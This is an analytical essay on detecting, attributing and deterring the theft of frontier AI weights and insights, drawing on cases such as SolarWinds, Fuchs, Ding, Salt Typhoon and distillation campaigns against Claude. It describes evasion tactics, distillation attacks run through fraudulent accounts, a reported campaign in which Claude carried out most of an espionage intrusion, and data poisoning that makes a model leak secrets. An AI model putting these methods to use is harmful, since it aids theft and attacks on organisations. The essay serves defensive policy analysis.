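Attackers with a larger budget can spend more on avoiding detection as well as on breaking in. The SolarWinds hackers used different internet addresses for each victim, so a defender who found one address could not use it to find the other victims. They stole the keys that issue digital passes and used them to log in as real employees. They also tampered with the process that turns source code into a finished program, not the code itself, so programmers who reread their code would see nothing wrong.

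Mandia thought these hackers cared more about staying hidden than about completing their mission. He said that when somebody detected them, they vanished until their next operation. This suggests a weakness in the Harris proposal, because making such a service take a theft more seriously might mostly make it more careful. In the payoff model, a thief who faces harsh retaliation has good reason to spend heavily on stealth.

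But the same behaviour also gives the proposal some support, because deterrence depends on hackers disliking exposure, and those who leave as soon as they are noticed plainly do. They may only be protecting their tools and methods, though, since a defender who studied these could make them useless in other operations. In that case, detection would end the attempt even without a threat of retaliation, but the hackers could try again with other tools.

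A defender can also make a thief less stealthy. Storm-0558 had used more sophisticated covert networks in the past. Microsoft believes that someone's earlier disruption of those networks forced the group to use simpler ones in 2023, which were easier to identify once the investigation had begun. The simpler networks did not expose the group by themselves, though, because the investigation

began with the State Department's alert. Edouard Harris wants counterintelligence officers to carry out this kind of disruption all the time. This seems to be among the most useful parts of his proposal, because it makes the thief spend money replacing what it has lost.

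### Too many alarms

Like the nuclear inspectors in the earlier example, a project that looks for something rare would get mostly false alarms. A project might have 1,000 staff who each work 250 days a year, which makes 250,000 working days. One employee is a thief who copies data on 25 days. Software flags 90% of those days and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other working days.

Over the year, the software raises about 22 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so only 8% of the alarms are real. This is still manageable, because investigators would have to check only about one alarm per working day. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of normal days, it would raise ten false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Tired investigators might then start to dismiss alarms, much as the Justice Department moved on from the odd traffic on its network in May 2020.

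Combining independent signals greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose one system monitors the network and another monitors the doors. Each flags 90% of the days when the thief is active, but also 1% of normal days. If investigators respond only when both systems flag the same day, they get about 20 correct alarms and 25 false ones a year, so 45% are real. This works only if the two systems make mistakes independently and the thief has to get past both. The door system won't detect a thief who sends everything over the network.

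Spies who watch a rival have a similar problem. RAND cites a press report that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Suppose a rival ran as many in a year, one of them against the AI project, and American spies noticed every one but didn't know the targets. They would have a one in 231 chance of guessing which was aimed at the project. If they knew that the project was secure enough to require a very large operation, and only ten of the 231 were that large, their chance would rise to one in ten. Size therefore helps spies identify the operation, but only if they can already see the rival's operations.

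### What is hard to hide

The cases suggest a rough ranking of the things a thief needs, ordered by how easily someone could notice each one. The ranking is a judgement based on a handful of operations, most of them against targets much less secure than the project would be.

| What the thief needs | How easy it is to notice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers and tools the state already has | Very hard | The state only has to reassign them, inside its own offices |
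| Backdoors planted earlier | Very hard until it uses them | The work took place years ago |
| Computers to run the stolen model | Hard | They belong to the thief, and running a model takes far less computing power than training one |
| Servers for controlling the break-in | Moderate | The thief can use new ones for each target, but somebody inside its network can find them |
| New recruits at the project | Fairly easy | Each person the thief approaches may report it |
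| Strangers and equipment at a remote site | Fairly easy | They have few innocent reasons to be there |
| Weeks or months of copying over a monitored link | Easy | The thief has to avoid detection every day |

A state can hide what it already owns and what it keeps at home much more easily than it can hide new activity at the place it wants to steal from. The Harris idea of watching a rival marshal its resources depends on detecting the activities in the first four rows, where a defender sees very little without a source inside the rival's organisation. A project's own security measures mostly affect the last three rows.

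A project should therefore care less about how much a theft would cost and more about how often the thief must make contact with its people, buildings and networks. A measure that costs a rival another $100 million in programmers' salaries may not make the theft easier to notice. Making the rival recruit a second engineer might cost the rival much less and be far more likely to expose the theft.

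## Which thefts would stay cheap and quiet?

Strict security does little against a thief who needs almost no contact with the project. An employee can memorize an idea and leave with it, and a rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers to customers. AI may also replace much of the large staff whose activity was supposed to reveal an intrusion.

### Spies who volunteer

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to England when the Nazis came to power. He later worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The US Army censored mail from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and kept its scientists under surveillance, but Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union crucial secrets. He had been spying since 1942, according to *Klaus Fuchs*, a history by MI5, the British security service.

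The people guarding the atom bomb project knew of some espionage attempts but believed that quick action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information", according to a 1944 internal history quoted in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). Catching some spies probably made them more confident that there were no others.

In 1949, weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, American codebreakers decrypted a 1944 Soviet message about the science of the bomb, and the FBI traced the information to Fuchs, according to Smithsonian Magazine. MI5 confronted him that December. He confessed a month later, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Some experts cited by the Nuclear Museum think his information helped the Soviet Union build the bomb one to two years sooner.

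The case supports Edouard Harris's view that a defender should watch the adversary as well as its own facilities, since a decrypted Soviet message exposed Fuchs. But the decryption came five years after the message was sent and seven years after he started spying. A warning that late would be useless to an AI project whose lead might be only months.

Fuchs also volunteered, so Soviet officers did not have to search for a willing scientist and risk being reported by a loyal one. A history published by the US Energy Department's information office, OSTI, describes a second volunteer, Theodore Hall, who contacted Soviet intelligence from Los Alamos in November 1944. Hall's information was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped confirm it.

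A volunteer still has to meet a courier or handler. If each meeting has the 2% chance of exposure used in the earlier examples, the total chance over ten meetings is only about 18%. Counterintelligence sometimes finds the courier or handler. Klehr and Haynes describe one such case in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. The FBI and Army Intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist, as a Soviet spy and watched his handler, who was living illegally in the United States, but Hiskey still got away with spying.

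The Harris strategy largely fails against a volunteer. The rival state spends almost nothing, so it makes no large effort that anyone could see. The defender has to hope to detect the meetings or read the rival's messages.

### Why ideas are hard to guard

Fuchs passed on a large amount of detailed physics, but an AI researcher might need only the ten-minute conversation that Harris and Harris's interviewees described. As public evidence that such ideas exist, Harris and Harris cite three conceptually simple techniques published by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They say the techniques together made DeepSeek's training more than ten times as efficient. If the three contributed equally, each a little more than doubled efficiency. This is good evidence that a few short ideas together can produce a tenfold gain, but weaker evidence that a single idea can.

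Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a small insight is hard to protect because it is easy to remember and repeat. A technique that many engineers need gives a spy more people to approach, and one that appears in code, slides and chat messages gives a hacker more places to look. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from how a finished model behaves. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at their workshop thought that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through a casual conversation at a party.

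The list of 44 ways to steal insights includes the 38 for stealing weights and six new ones. The new ones include drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 participating experts consistently ranked spying through people as the most serious threat. They also judged that even an OC1 attacker, who has a budget of up to $1,000, could feasibly use several routes, including former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

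The security bar for insights at an ordinary company could therefore be as low as $1,000. A hardened project should do much better. RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) give an idea of what that would take. Each level includes the corresponding protections for weights and adds others.

| Level | Meant to stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Intrusion detection, private AI systems for internal tests |
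| ISL2 | Opportunistic professional hackers (OC2) | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Formal compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | Cryptographic barriers between compartments, searches at exits, strict rules on foreign travel |
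| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | No shared staff between the top compartments, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The most important measure is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that each person knows only part of it. Suppose a project has five insights that each double the efficiency of training. Together they give a 32-fold gain, but if each is kept in its own compartment, a spy in one compartment can steal only the insight held there, which gives a twofold gain.

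Compartments can also make a small theft conspicuous. In the earlier recruitment example, a spy had a 50% chance of getting one recruit before anyone reported an approach. The chance of getting five recruits, one for each compartment, would be only about 3%. This is the effect the Harris brothers want, but it disappears if a single insight gives a tenfold gain by itself, or if the people who know the secrets volunteer.

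ISL5 would greatly hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which ISL5 makes very difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights. The experts mostly agreed about the drawbacks but disagreed about whether the added security justified them.

RAND also lists the canary trap, which can make a leak traceable. The project plants misinformation, typically by giving each group a slightly different version of a document. Four details that can each take two forms give 16 versions, so a leaked copy could show which of 16 teams it came from. But a spy who passes on only the main idea might leave those details out, and the project would still need to see what the rival had received.

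### An engineer with a cloud account

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole far more than anyone could memorise. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. During this time he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and later he was founding another. In December 2023, about 19 months after the first uploads and while still working at Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

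In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because there was not enough evidence of that intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The theft convictions stood. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus a day, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing.

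It would therefore be wrong to cite the case as a proven theft by the Chinese state. It is better evidence that a theft can succeed with little skill or organization. The judge described Ding's conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet he took thousands of pages from one of the world's most capable technology companies.

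A well-run project ought to stop this particular theft. Monitoring software would have many chances to detect nearly a year of uploads, and a network with no outside connection would block them. To catch document theft, the project needs to look for unusual behaviour by a single employee. Looking for a large operation would not help, because there may not be one.

### Staff under pressure

A state can also force someone to help. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China's security services pressure people through relatives, money and other ties in China. The pressure may begin with a relative's healthcare or career and escalate to confiscating property, imprisoning relatives and intimidating people in the United States. These professionals' job was to counter such operations, so their testimony may be better evidence of the cases they saw than of how common coercion is.

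Someone under this kind of pressure is a victim, and coming from a particular country is not evidence of disloyalty. Harris and Harris themselves call Chinese researchers' contributions to American technology invaluable. A person is vulnerable when a hostile state can reach someone or something they care about, which can be true of people of any nationality.

Suspecting everyone with foreign ties would also be poor security. Suppose 400 of a project's 1,000 employees have close relatives abroad, and a state is coercing two of them. A policy that suspected all 400 would be wrong about 398. It would also overlook somebody like Hall, an American who volunteered to spy.

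The project could instead make it safe to report a threat. Employees have more reason to report a threat against a parent if they expect help than if they expect to lose their job. In the recruitment example, doubling the share of employees who report approaches cuts the spy's chance of getting even one recruit from 50% to 33%. Coercion weakens the strategy less than volunteering does, because the state has to contact the employee, and each threat gives the defender a chance to find out.

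### If AI does the research

One reply is that fewer people may soon know the secrets. Harris and Harris expected in 2025 that AI agents would soon do most or all AI research. Insiders told them that by February of that year, AI had already written as much as half of the code at some labs.

Limiting how many people know an insight could make a leak much less likely. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year. If 200 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. If only ten know it, the chance is about 5%. Ten people are also much easier to vet, protect and house near the site than 200. But a rival would have reason to put a great deal of effort into targeting those ten, so the chance of a leak per person would probably rise.

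Automation also moves secrets from people's heads into computers, where a thief might get them in other ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with access to the whole codebase could reveal one team's work to another team. An attacker might also tamper with training data so that a model reveals insights on request.

Limiting outgoing data is the best protection for weights, but it would hardly help against the theft of ideas that can be explained briefly. A ten-minute explanation might fill 10 kilobytes as text. RAND's suggested limit would allow 3 kilobytes per second for a 2-terabyte model, so the explanation would get out in under four seconds. A project run mostly by AI could have far fewer potential spies, but it would still have to check the content of the data leaving its network as well as the amount.

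### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do it too, without breaking in, if it can ask the stronger model enough questions.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese companies each ran such a campaign, together using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek held over 150,000 of these exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. The companies mostly wanted to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using other software.

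Each account averaged only about 690 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily match. But the pattern across accounts looked abnormal. Many sent repetitive prompts aimed at the same narrow abilities, and some DeepSeek accounts had synchronised activity and shared payment methods. Anthropic used internet addresses, data attached to the requests and tips from other companies to work out who was responsible. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

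Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Just Security notes that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

OpenAI found a more thinly spread campaign in July 2026. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that activity was low on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. Each user sent an average of four, so OpenAI would have learned very little from looking at any one of them. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when the company says it fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not compromise a database or break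 its encryption.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot but published no technical evidence. It told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic had explained its methods in more detail but had not published the underlying data.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation. They accused six Chinese AI companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Claiming that the government was aware of the extraction is much weaker than claiming that it directed it. The agencies also believe that distillation is central to these companies' AI development, and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude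 Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1. The inconsistency does not undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have supported separately, but it is a reason to be careful with the specifics. American companies also have a commercial interest in attributing their rivals' progress to distillation.

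The Harris proposal relies on a link between cost and visibility that does not hold for distillation. If Anthropic's 16.5 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, at a hypothetical price of $15 per million tokens, they would have cost about $500,000. This is within the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation, yet the campaigns left millions of records on the defender's own computers. To detect distillation, defenders need a different signature, coordination among accounts that look harmless individually.

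The agencies list some signs to look for, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate. They recommend that companies share information, because a campaign may use several providers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This makes the theft less valuable, so it could discourage theft even if nobody punishes the thief.

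Detection has not stopped the practice. Anthropic publicly named Moonshot in February, and if OpenAI is right, people working for Moonshot were involved in another campaign five months later. Anthropic's September findings, reported by the radio station WDEZ, covered seven China-based labs. They included what Anthropic called the largest attack of this kind, by operators it linked to Alibaba.

A government project could avoid most of this by not letting outsiders use its best model. If it did, a limit on outgoing data would help against large campaigns. At about four bytes per token, the 16.5 million exchanges would total 132 gigabytes and take about 17 months to send at 3 kilobytes per second. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would take less than five days, so a small campaign limited to the most useful answers could still succeed.

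### An intrusion with few intruders

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group it believed worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service in mid-September, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts.

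If AI did 80 to 90% of the work in an OC5 operation, the operation might need 100 to 200 people instead of 1,000, close to RAND's figure for OC4. An OC4 operation might need only 10 to 20, not many more than an OC3 criminal group. The reduction would probably be smaller, because Anthropic's 80 to 90% estimate covers only the hacking. RAND's figures also include people who recruit spies and carry out physical operations, and AI cannot replace them as easily.

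Evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes suspects ranging from state-sponsored groups to criminals and politically motivated individuals. According to CyberScoop's summary, the findings show that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases include a Russian-aligned campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. WDEZ reports that AI directly executed or coordinated most of the operations, and that people often supervised rather than hacked.

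These cases do not show what resources an attack on a hardened site would take. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and novel, not typical, and it could include only attackers it had caught. On the other hand, apart from one distillation case, none of them involved its strongest classes of model. Somebody with a better model could presumably do more with the same number of people.

Defenders may lose little if attackers no longer need a large staff that could be detected. The 1,000 engineers who may have worked on the SolarWinds hack apparently went unnoticed beforehand. If defenders could not see those engineers, replacing 900 of them with AI would make the hack only slightly harder to detect.

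Strong security was supposed to leave investigators with a short list of suspects, because few groups could defeat it. If AI lets smaller states, criminal groups or a team of 20 skilled people defeat it too, investigators lose that advantage.

Anthropic caught the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its AI, which left a record on its computers. That also offers limited reassurance, because a state can run an openly available model on its own machines, where no outside provider is watching. The defender would then have to detect the attack in the project's network, perhaps by noticing requests sent faster than any person could send them. An attacker can slow the software down, but that gives up some of the advantage of using AI.

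AI-run intrusion weakens the Harris strategy but doesn't defeat it. A team of ten with excellent AI still has to move data across a monitored link or, if the network has no outside connection, have somebody inside the building. The project should rely on detecting theft at those points and stop treating a large attacking team as the warning sign.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attacker finds them.

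Finding more flaws can also lead to more attacks. If AI doubles the number of flaws that people report in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers still exploit 1.4% of them, the number they exploit rises from 700 to 1,400. But defenders can fix a flaw once someone reports it, and a state that had been saving that flaw for a secret operation may lose the use of it.

Suppose a state has one secret exploit for each of the eight independent layers that RAND suggests for SL5. If defenders find and fix 30% of such flaws each year, the chance that all eight exploits still work after a year is about 6%. If AI raises that rate to 60%, the chance falls below 0.1%. The state can also use AI to find replacements, so the outcome depends on which side searches faster and whether defenders install the fixes.

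A closed project has some advantages in that race. It can keep the software around its weights small, have AI examine all of it before use, and install fixes without waiting for millions of customers. An attacker may not have a copy of the code to search. An ordinary research network, with thousands of programs and constant changes, would benefit much less.

AI could also help with false alarms. In the earlier example, software that wrongly flagged 1% of normal working days produced about ten false alarms a day. If an AI system correctly dismissed 90% of them, investigators would have only about one a day to check. This would be dangerous if the system also dismissed real thefts, so the project would need to test it with staged ones. Anthropic already uses automated classifiers to find distillation campaigns, though those campaigns give a classifier many more examples to learn from than a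 single theft of weights would.

Much of this work remains to be done. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Ranked by importance, a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI came first, sharing information about incidents second, and research on using AI to write more secure code fifth. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, although those companies could not sell a government deterrence strategy.

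If AI made software more secure, more thieves would try to recruit employees, whom AI can't secure in the same way. That could help a project trying to make theft visible, provided that employees feel safe reporting approaches from spies.

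## Would a detected theft be attributed and punished?

A government that detects a theft still has to work out who did it and impose a serious punishment. The United States has been fairly good at identifying the culprit but has often held back from serious punishment, at least when it suspected China of spying.

### Whom the evidence has to convince

Gekker and colleagues write that the US government can generally trace major cyber operations, often to a specific group, but finds it harder to produce proof that the public will believe. How much proof the government needs depends on what it wants to do next.

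| Audience | When its belief matters | Evidence that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The president and senior officials | Any response, including a secret one | Intercepted messages, a source inside the rival's spy service |
| Allied governments | Joint sanctions or a joint accusation | Some of the same intelligence, or their own |
| A court | Prosecuting a particular person | Evidence that prosecutors can show a jury and that proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt |
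| The public and other states | Costly retaliation that needs wide support | Details that outside experts can check |

Governments are often most reluctant to publish their best evidence, because it can reveal how they got it. If American spies are watching the thieves through a hacked camera, releasing a picture from it would lead the thieves to look for the camera. Losing that source would be a serious setback for a government AI project, because the source that identified the first thief could also give warning of the next one.

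The government has sometimes acted on an attribution that not everyone accepted. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at the film studio Sony Pictures and released its internal emails. The FBI blamed North Korea less than a month later, citing similarities in the malware and internet addresses, and said it was holding back other evidence to protect its sources. Several outside security experts were unconvinced, but President Obama imposed sanctions on North Korean organisations and officials in early January. Later that month The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had got into North Korean networks before the attack, which would explain the government's confidence.

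An espionage conviction requires more proof of state involvement than sanctions do. The judge who overturned Linwei Ding's espionage convictions in August 2026 found that nothing at trial tied his Chinese colleagues to the Chinese government. On 19 October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft from Google, including Ding's start-up and the venture capital firm MiraclePlus, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). All five are companies, so the United States did not need to show that the Chinese state had ordered anything.

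After a theft of weights, it would matter a great deal whether a state ordered the theft or a company acted on its own. A state can hire a contractor to do its hacking, or let a company steal and then ask for a share. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries issued an advisory on hacking that overlaps with the work of Salt Typhoon, a group that broke into American phone companies. The agencies named three Chinese companies that they said had supplied China's intelligence services. A government could simplify the problem by declaring in advance that it will hold a state responsible if that state's agencies run a stolen model, whoever stole it. Investigators would then need to find out who is using the weights rather than who ordered the theft, though they might never detect a model that a rival runs in secret.

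Technical clues can also point to a country without showing who knew what. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House investigation into three Chinese state-owned firms that had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States. One of the networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This is suggestive, but traffic passes through many networks whose owners don't know what it contains. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts said the accusations lacked a factual basis. An accused state will probably say this whatever the evidence is. Convincing allies matters more, because sanctions hurt less if allied companies take over the trade.

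False flags are a problem with human spies as well as hackers. If an engineer would refuse to help a recruiter's country, the recruiter can pretend to work for a different country or a rival company. The engineer could then confess everything, pass a lie detector test and still name the wrong culprit.

### What followed earlier thefts

Jeremie Harris's complaint that the United States lets adversaries operate on its soil without responding is mostly right about spying, though there are exceptions.

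In mid-2014 hackers copied background investigation files on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. They also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. OPM detected the intrusion in April 2015 but did not discover until June that the investigation files had been copied. Applicants for security clearances have to list relatives, foreign contacts and debts, so the files would still help a spy decide whom to approach at a government AI project.

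James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. The Obama administration never formally accused China and imposed no sanctions. Officials told The Washington Post that they held back partly because they were reluctant to reveal their evidence. Clapper said that you had to "kind of salute the Chinese", and that American spies would not have hesitated given the same chance.

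The administration took a harder line on the theft of company secrets. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American firms. In September 2015, shortly before a state visit by Xi Jinping, it was considering its first sanctions under a new executive order that let it freeze foreign hackers' assets (Fortune, 2015). Xi sent his domestic security chief to Washington for talks. On 25 September Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying on governments, so it would not have prohibited the OPM theft.

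The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi on commercial cyber theft, which followed an American threat of sanctions, is the best evidence that a threat of punishment can change China's behaviour on theft. The security firm FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that Xi's military reforms and the public exposure of Chinese hackers had contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The threat may therefore have led to two or three years of partial restraint. Though poor for a permanent policy, that would be quite a good result for an AI project that needs to protect its lead for only a few years.

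The more recent test is Salt Typhoon, which the public learned of in autumn 2024. By then its hackers had breached nearly all the big American phone companies over several years, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) quotes an FBI official who said the group had probably "stolen information from nearly every American."

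The Biden administration sanctioned one company in Sichuan in January 2025, days before leaving office. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025), summarising a Financial Times report, says the Trump administration planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, but halted the plan to protect a trade truce. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) said that December that the administration had yet to respond publicly. This overlooks the joint advisory of August, which named companies but did not punish anyone.

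Some decisions instead reversed or shelved security measures. Regulators voted in November 2025 to roll back the security rules for phone companies that the hack had prompted. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on selling Chinese equipment to US data centres. The equipment restrictions would have addressed one of the supply chain risks that Harris and Harris found.

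By May 2026 the administration had still not responded in proportion to the hack, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In September two senators proposed new but voluntary security practices for phone companies.

The government has been more willing to take away hackers' tools. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized web domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used against critical infrastructure. *US Disrupts Chinese State-Sponsored Hacking Tools* (Arghire, 2026) describes the seizure of two more tools, MicroScan and FishHub, about six weeks later. These seizures are useful, but they impose little on the state behind the hackers beyond the work of replacing the tools.

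The sanctions over Ding's theft are the clearest case of the United States punishing Chinese firms for stealing AI secrets. Beijing strongly objected (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). The United States imposed them less than a month after the two countries had extended their trade truce by two months (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026), so the truce does not rule out every sanction. But the sanctions came three and a half years after Ding's main series of uploads ended, and they targeted five companies linked to one engineer, which are much easier to punish than a spy ministry.

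The United States may also have retaliated in secret. President Trump said he had told Xi that "we do a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). But retaliation cannot deter Xi if he doesn't know about it. Even if Chinese officials noticed a secret counter-attack and understood why it happened, North Korea and Russia would learn nothing from it.

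Jeremie Harris blamed American restraint on a fear of escalation. In the Salt Typhoon case, the reported reason was trade, as the government wanted China to keep buying farm goods and supplying the rare earths that American manufacturers need. A rival with such leverage can expect some protection from punishment even when its guilt is clear.

### Why states put up with spying

The United States finds it awkward to punish spying because it spies too. "We spy like hell on them too," Trump told reporters after meeting Xi in May 2026. He suggested that the two countries do the same things, which CSIS called a surprising concession. Clapper said something similar about the OPM breach in 2015, under Obama, so this attitude is probably not peculiar to Trump.

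Governments also have settled ways of dealing with spies. No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime. States imprison or expel the agents they catch, and the governments that sent them usually expect this. An attack that destroys property or kills people can count as a use of force, and a serious one gives the victim state a legal right to defend itself.

The Sony and OPM cases fit this pattern. President Obama punished North Korea within six weeks of an attack that wrecked Sony Pictures' computers, but never publicly punished China for taking the Office of Personnel Management's files on 21.5 million people. The comparison is imperfect because China is much riskier to confront than North Korea.

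Edouard Harris's cruise missile example is a weak guide to how a president would respond to theft. Any president would face enormous pressure to respond to a missile strike. But the public may never hear about a theft of weights, so a president who doesn't want to damage relations with China can keep quiet about it.

Even preparing to sabotage infrastructure has not always led to punishment. A Chinese military hacking group called Volt Typhoon has hacked into American power grids, water plants and transport systems, apparently to disrupt them in a war over Taiwan. *Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) argued that getting these hackers out should start with the May summit. When reporters asked Trump about the intrusions after the summit, he replied, "Well, you don't know that," though he added that it was very possible.

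Moving AI development into a government project could make outrage over a theft even harder to sustain. If China steals weights from a private laboratory to help its own companies, it breaks the promise Xi made in 2015. But the weights of a secret state project would be the kind of target spies have traditionally pursued, like the design of a bomber. The United States would presumably try to steal a Chinese project's weights too.

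### A theft that nobody can undo

Sanctions work best when the target can end them by changing course. For example, a state can withdraw troops or release a prisoner, and others can check that it has done so. But nobody can prove that a thief who returns a file has kept no copy, so the victim can only ask for a promise not to steal again.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that China could rapidly adapt stolen models to its own ends. A thief could have used the model for months by the time investigators were sure who had stolen it.

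A rival may doubt that the victim would retaliate after a theft, because retaliation would cost the victim money and no longer recover anything. The earlier worked example with a high bar and harsher retaliation assumed that the victim always retaliates once it has identified the thief, and the thief expected to lose $5 billion. If the thief thinks the chance of retaliation after identification is only 50%, its expected loss from retaliation falls from $54 billion to $27 billion, and it expects a net gain of $22 billion (50 − 27 − 1). Deterrence in this example requires the thief to believe that the chance is at least 91%. After the response to Salt Typhoon, it is hard to see why China would believe that.

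Threatening a harsher punishment might not deter theft. If a rival's leaders expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power, perhaps only a threat of war would outweigh the gains from stealing it, and a threat to go to war over a copied file would be hard to believe.

Punishment could still be worthwhile if the thief will need to steal again. Models become outdated quickly, and CSIS puts the American lead over China at months, not years. Suppose each successful theft costs the United States $60 billion, and a rival's next attempt would have a 50% chance of success. If retaliating costs $10 billion and has a 40% chance of deterring that attempt, it saves an expected 0.4 × 0.5 × 60 = $12 billion, slightly more than it costs. But the stolen model might help the thief build its own successor. If this halves the chance that the thief will need to try again, the expected saving falls to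 $6 billion, which is less than the cost of retaliating.

A defender who gets early warning may not need to punish anyone. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that T-Mobile avoided the worst of the Salt Typhoon campaign this way. After months of looking for suspicious activity in 2024, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. The case is unusual, since Salt Typhoon compromised hundreds of companies, but it shows that a few alert people with permission to disconnect systems can sometimes do more than a government's threats.

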